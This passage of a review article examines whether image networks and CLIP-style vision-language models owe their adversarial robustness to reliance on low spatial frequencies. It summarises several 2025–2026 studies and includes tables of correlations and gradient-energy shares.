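If robust networks favour low frequencies, training a network to favour them might make it robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this with convolutional networks, each trained both to classify images and to match the activity those images produced in one region of the human visual system. Matching later regions, which represent whole objects better, made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks.

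The researchers measured each network's frequency profile by attacking it and recording how the power of the image changes that fooled it was divided among frequency bands. They then checked whether robustness rose or fell with the share of power in each band.

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

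The more robust networks had a smaller share in the highest octave and larger shares in two lower bands. One of these, from 28 to 56 cycles, is the band in which noise most disrupts human recognition. Some apparent relocation was inevitable because the profile consists of shares, which must rise in some bands when they fall in another. A simple split into low and high frequencies can also hide part of the pattern, such as the negative correlation at 7 to 14 cycles.

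Shao and colleagues tested whether the shift causes the robustness by imposing it on ordinary networks. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase outside a chosen band, so that only that band kept its normal structure. They then attacked the resulting networks and confirmed that the profiles had moved towards the chosen bands.

Favouring 28 to 56 cycles made the networks less robust than ordinary training did, even though this band had the strongest correlation with robustness. Favouring low frequencies made them slightly more robust at best, although it shifted their profile much more than brain guidance had. Favouring both bands produced the profile closest to that of the guided networks, but it again reduced robustness.

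They also tried the reverse, scrambling only one band. Scrambling the 28 to 56 cycle band reduced robustness, but less than scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles. The human band therefore doesn't seem to be uniquely necessary for robustness in these networks.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies mostly accompanies more human-like image representations and isn't the main cause of the robustness. They imposed the frequency profile by altering the training images, and another method might work better. Still, a model's frequency profile is evidently a poor guide to its robustness, and a more robust model may still use fine detail.

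### Training that widens the range

The clearest case of addition comes from networks trained on both blurred and sharp images. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* tested such a network on band-pass images, which keep only the frequencies between two limits. The researchers made these images by subtracting a strongly blurred copy of a photograph from a less blurred one. The network trained on both kinds of image recognised objects over a wider range of bands than the other networks in the study.

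This test measures what a network can do with each band alone. When all the bands are present, the network may still depend mostly on one.

*FastDINOv2* (2025) applies a similar idea to self-supervised training, with more mixed results. It trains a DINOv2-type model on coarse image content first and adds fine detail later. On a Fourier heatmap, the model made fewer errors than the usual DINOv2 at most frequencies, with the largest improvement at low to middle frequencies. But it was more sensitive to stripes at middle to high frequencies, so some of its weakness had moved into that range.

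Reliance can also move from low frequencies to higher ones. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on textured images after removing the few lowest frequencies, on which ordinary networks relied most. The new networks used higher frequencies more evenly and, in some cases, were up to 40% more accurate in fog. Removing the lowest frequencies forced this shift, but the result also shows that relying on low frequencies doesn't always make a network robust.

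### CLIP's gradient and its first layer

The evidence so far comes mostly from small or medium-sized networks. For large pretrained models, the most detailed frequency analyses come from research on defending CLIP against adversarial attacks.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how strongly CLIP's error responds to small changes at each frequency. This sensitivity, given by the gradient of the error, extended well into the middle and high frequencies. The table shows how the gradient's energy was divided across frequencies in four CLIP encoders.

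| Encoder | Low frequencies (%) | Middle and high frequencies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.8 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.0 | 89.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 10.7 | 89.3 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 5.2 | 94.8 |

The paper takes this as a sign that CLIP puts too much weight on middle and high frequencies, but most of the frequency grid lies in that range. If "low" means up to 30 cycles per image, as in the paper's lowest attack band, low frequencies cover only about 6% of the grid for a 224-pixel image. A gradient spread evenly over all frequencies would then have about 94% of its energy in the middle and high range, slightly more than the gradients of the three 224-pixel encoders have.

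The same calculation could explain the result for 336-pixel images. A larger image has more high frequencies, so the "low" band would cover only 2.5% of its grid. This encoder's lower share therefore doesn't show that it responds more strongly to any particular fine pattern.

The gradient shows that CLIP still responds to high frequencies, and the attacks confirm it. When Nie and colleagues restricted an attack to low frequencies, it had to change pixels by up to 16 grey levels to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack limited to 2 levels.

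CLIP can also do without much of this detail. Low-pass filtering 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs changed the encoder's output only slightly, even when the filter removed a lot. The output for adversarial images changed sharply, because the filter removed the part that misled the model. Even a small change in the output could make CLIP confuse two similar classes, so these results don't prove that fine detail is useless to it.

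High sensitivity combined with fairly stable output on filtered photographs fits addition better than removal. So does the earlier blurring experiment, in which a different CLIP model could work without fine detail but used it when it was available. But to confirm addition, the same tests would have to show that a smaller or less heavily trained model works less well from coarse information.

CLIP also has weaknesses outside the high-frequency band. An attack that changed the colours of the whole image reduced its accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%. The defence proposed by Nie and colleagues compares each image with a low-pass filtered copy. It raised accuracy only to 3.7%, because the filter does not remove such colour changes.

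*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, examined how further training on adversarial images changes CLIP. After this training, the filters in CLIP's first layer, the patch embedding, consistently responded more strongly to low frequencies and less strongly to high ones, so the layer worked more like a low-pass filter.

One experiment tested how much the patch embedding mattered by replacing parts of an ordinary CLIP model with the corresponding parts of a robust one. Under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels, the ordinary model got every image wrong. Replacing only the patch embedding raised accuracy to 55%, and also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 81%. Replacing later layers added little robustness and tended to reduce accuracy on kinds of images that the robust training hadn't included.

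In the robust model, the first attention block also responded much less to the image. Its outputs for random photographs had an average similarity of 0.95 to its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. Robustness therefore depends on more than the change in frequency.

Within the first layer, the response shifted from high frequencies to low ones. "Low" covers a fairly wide range here, because a filter 16 pixels wide can't distinguish an even surface from a pattern much coarser than one cycle per patch (14 cycles across a 224-pixel image). Adversarial training gave CLIP this low-pass layer, which training on hundreds of millions of web images had not produced.

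### Does size alone change the bands?

Larger models are often more robust, but it is rarely clear in which bands. Kim and colleagues attacked models by changing pixels, phase or stripe strength. ViT-L was more robust than ViT-B, and ResNet-152 was more robust than ResNet-50, against all three types of attack. This suggests that greater size doesn't merely move the weakness from one type of attack to another, but the comparison didn't separate low frequencies from high ones.

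Comparing the four CLIP encoders comes closer to testing the effect of model size. The low-frequency share of the gradient was almost the same in ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14, at 11.0% and 10.7%. However, these two models also differ in patch size, and shares don't show whether the response became stronger or weaker in all bands at once.

Larger vision-language models aren't clearly more robust either. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, shifted, cropped, rotated and rescaled images, or added text to them, and asked models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA families multiple-choice questions. At least one of these changes altered the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's answer for 38% of the images. Larger models were more accurate but just as sensitive, or more so. Most of these changes affect many frequencies at once, so the results don't show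 which band was responsible.

*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) separated the frequency bands and found that high-frequency corruptions had the smallest effect on vision-language models in three of four experiments. It also estimated that the language part of a model places only 3% to 5% of its attention weight on the highest band of image frequencies. If the estimate comes from attention to image tokens, it misses any fine detail inside a token. The encoder could then respond strongly to small patterns, as CLIP's gradient suggests, while the language part attends mainly to the coarse arrangement of tokens.

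Şirin and colleagues found that, on textured images, pretrained models can also depend too heavily on a few low frequencies, and that large models can reduce this dependence. Size may help, but their general-purpose models, which ranged from an 86-million-parameter DINOv2 to an 840-million-parameter DINOv3, also differ in training.

Chang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size band by band when they compared two CLIP ResNets, with 50 and 101 layers. Before fine-tuning, the deeper network was more sensitive to low and middle frequencies, while its sensitivity to high frequencies was relatively low, which looks like a shift between bands. After fine-tuning, it was more sensitive than the smaller network to both high and low frequencies, which looks more like an addition than a shift. However, the study measured sensitivity rather than reliance, and two networks can't establish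 a trend. No published study seems to have tracked reliance across all bands while changing only a model's size.
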